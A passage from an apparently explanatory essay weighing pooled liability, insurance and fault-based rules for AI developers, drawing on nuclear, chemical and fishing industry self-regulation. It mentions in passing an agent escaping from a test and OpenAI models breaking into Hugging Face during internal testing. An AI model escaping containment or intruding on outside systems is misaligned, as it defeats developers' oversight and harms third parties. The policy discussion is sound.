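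The companies that joined Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than similar companies. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their industries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They concluded that Responsible Care had not made its members improve faster, but were cautious about saying it had made them worse. Members might also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more accurately.

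The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison could have made Responsible Care look very successful. The same caution applies to INPO's figures. But King and Lenox suggest that INPO might have done better because it had fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator could punish a bad operator. Responsible Care had only peer pressure, which one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

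The association later changed the programme. In 2002 an industry official told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that the association had introduced a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's results don't apply to those later rules.

### One catch limit for a group of boats

Fishermen in New England have gone further than the chemical companies by sharing legal liability. Since 2010, most of the region's groundfish boats, which catch cod, haddock, flounder and similar species, have worked in groups called sectors. Federal regulators give each sector an annual limit for each stock, based mainly on its members' past catches. If ten boats each bring a 2% share of a stock to their sector, the sector may catch 20%, and its members decide how to divide it.

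A sector that exceeds its limit must buy unused quota from another sector or have the excess deducted from its limit the next year. Its members may also be jointly and severally liable for exceeding the limit, misreporting their catch and throwing back legal-sized fish. For most other offences, only the people on the boat that broke the rules are liable. Sectors therefore use contracts and internal penalties to make a member that breaks the rules pay the others back.

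The worst breach came from Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the region's largest fleets and was president of Sector IX, based in New Bedford, Massachusetts. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to mislabelling nearly 800,000 pounds of fish, partly by passing off species with tight limits as haddock. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. That November, federal regulators stopped the whole sector from fishing, saying it had failed to account for its catch or prevent further violations.

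The members had a financial reason to catch Rafael, but he controlled most of the sector's boats. An AI pool could have the same problem if one or two developers dominated it and its inspectors. Sectors also couldn't save the fish. In 2013, regulators cut the catch limit for Gulf of Maine cod by more than three-quarters because scientists had found far fewer cod than expected.

### Would rival developers inspect one another?

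On the five tests, AI developers resemble the chemical companies more than the nuclear operators.

| Test | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care | Groundfish sectors | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable? | Mostly, through inspections and damage claims | Emissions yes, but the programme set no levels | Landings yes, discards less so | Compute yes, danger poorly |
| Closed membership? | Yes, operators need a licence | No | Partly, since permit holders can fish outside a sector | No |
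| Effective outside sanction? | Yes | No | Yes, though slow to stop Rafael | Not yet |
| Direct rivals? | Rarely in 1979 | Often | Yes, but quotas soften it | Yes |
| Repairable? | Partly, but not deaths | Partly | Slowly, if the stock recovers | Perhaps not |

In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly and sold electricity at prices set by regulators. A utility in Illinois couldn't take customers from one in Pennsylvania, so it lost almost nothing by explaining how to run a reactor safely and could lose a great deal by keeping quiet. According to Devanney, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with essentially the same failure 18 months before Three Mile Island, but other plants didn't hear about it.

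Low rivalry probably mattered most when INPO was starting. Many states have opened their electricity markets to competition since the late 1990s, and INPO has continued to operate. But a nuclear operator can still share a safer procedure without helping a rival make a better product, because electricity is the same whoever generates it.

The oil industry is a closer comparison for AI. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the oil spill commission recommended a safety institute like INPO but expected more trouble with trade secrets and antitrust law, because oil companies compete and use different technology. The commission also wanted the institute to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 2011 the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety inside that lobby group.

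An inspector on loan from a competing AI developer would be even harder to accept. Someone from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to train a better model. The inspector's employer would also gain if Anthropic got a bad grade and had to delay a release. Using embedded evaluators who work for none of the developers would avoid both problems, but it would give up some of the expertise that INPO gets by borrowing people from other plants.

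Rivalry can even cancel the financial incentive a pool creates. In the invented accident, each innocent developer pays $4 billion. If it gains customers worth $5 billion from the culprit, it ends up $1 billion ahead, so it has little reason to prevent the accident. Nuclear operators couldn't profit like that in 1979. A pool would work better for AI accidents that scare customers away from every developer or lead the government to shut down all the developers.

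Developers could still share safety information that reveals little about their models' capabilities, such as how an agent escaped from a test. Lawyers are already advising them on the legal risks of such cooperation, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

### Insuring a loss nobody can pay

Cristian Trout, who works on AI insurance, wrote two papers in 2024 about adapting the nuclear system to AI. In the first, he proposed making developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI incidents, up to a limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, as a reactor's owner is, so victims wouldn't have to work out whether to sue the developer, the cloud company or the user. Because insurers would have to pay for accidents, he expected them to study the risks, inspect developers and lobby for stricter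 safety rules.

Private insurers can't cover the largest risks, so Trout proposed in the second paper that the government insure them and charge developers a compulsory fee. Experts would estimate the risk from each developer, using a survey method that rewards honest answers. If they estimated a 0.1% chance per year that a developer would cause a $1 trillion disaster, its fee would be $1 billion a year. Halving that risk would save the developer $500 million a year, even before any accident. The fees could help fund safety research.

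This fixes the problem that a bankrupt or defunct company can't pay damages. But the fee is only as accurate as the experts' estimate. If they were wrong by a factor of ten, the developer would pay $100 million or $10 billion instead of $1 billion. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling has the same weakness.

Weil thinks courts should consider making developers pay for uninsurable risks by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would be based on the risk the developer took. Suppose some careless conduct has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million breach and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If a court can collect only after the smaller breach, which happens one time in ten, it would have to award $1 billion to charge the developer for that risk.

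That award would be 100 times the actual damage. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Courts would therefore have to make an exception for catastrophic risk, or legislators would have to find another way to charge for it.

For smaller losses, Weil wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance from the time they start using a model internally, or earlier. This is sensible, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A law that required insurance only after public release wouldn't have covered that break-in.

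*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Trout and Weil, makes a more modest proposal. It recommends that governments quickly decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and that they require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for those risks. Neither step creates a pool, but both would make it clearer before an accident who is insured.

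A pool of four developers would also spread the risk badly. To raise as much as 95 reactors do at $166 million each, every developer would have to pay almost $4 billion. The developers may also use similar safety methods, so one flaw could cause several accidents at once. And if a disaster made investors abandon AI, the members might be unable to pay when victims needed the money. They could reduce that risk by paying part of the money in advance into a fund that holds assets unrelated to AI.

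### Amodei's case for fault

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that innocent developers should pay for a rival's mistake. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says companies should answer for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that responsibility "should be apportioned based on fault". He presents this as keeping existing liability law, and wants regulation as well.

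His principle is fair to careful developers and gives each one a reason to avoid blame. It also answers the objection that collective restraint would replace individual accountability. But in the hypothetical case, the victims get nothing if the developer was careful and only a quarter of their loss if it was careless.

Even when two developers are at fault, the victims may not be fully compensated. Suppose the harm is $20 billion, and a court assigns 70% of the blame to the developer with $5 billion and 30% to a richer one. Their shares are $14 billion and $6 billion. If each owes only its own share, the victims receive $11 billion, because the first developer can pay only $5 billion. Under joint and several liability, the richer developer would have to pay $15 billion, and the victims would receive the full $20 billion. Amodei's wording seems to favour having each developer owe only its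 own share, though he doesn't discuss what should happen when a company can't pay.

Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up". Amodei agrees that it isn't enough. But regulation can only make an accident less likely, and it doesn't compensate anyone if one happens.

A law could combine liability for fault with a shared pool. The three innocent developers would pay the victims $12 billion straight away, and the pool would then have a claim against the developer at fault. If that developer survived and repaid $1 billion a year, the others would recover their money after twelve years, without interest. If it went bankrupt, they might get nothing back.
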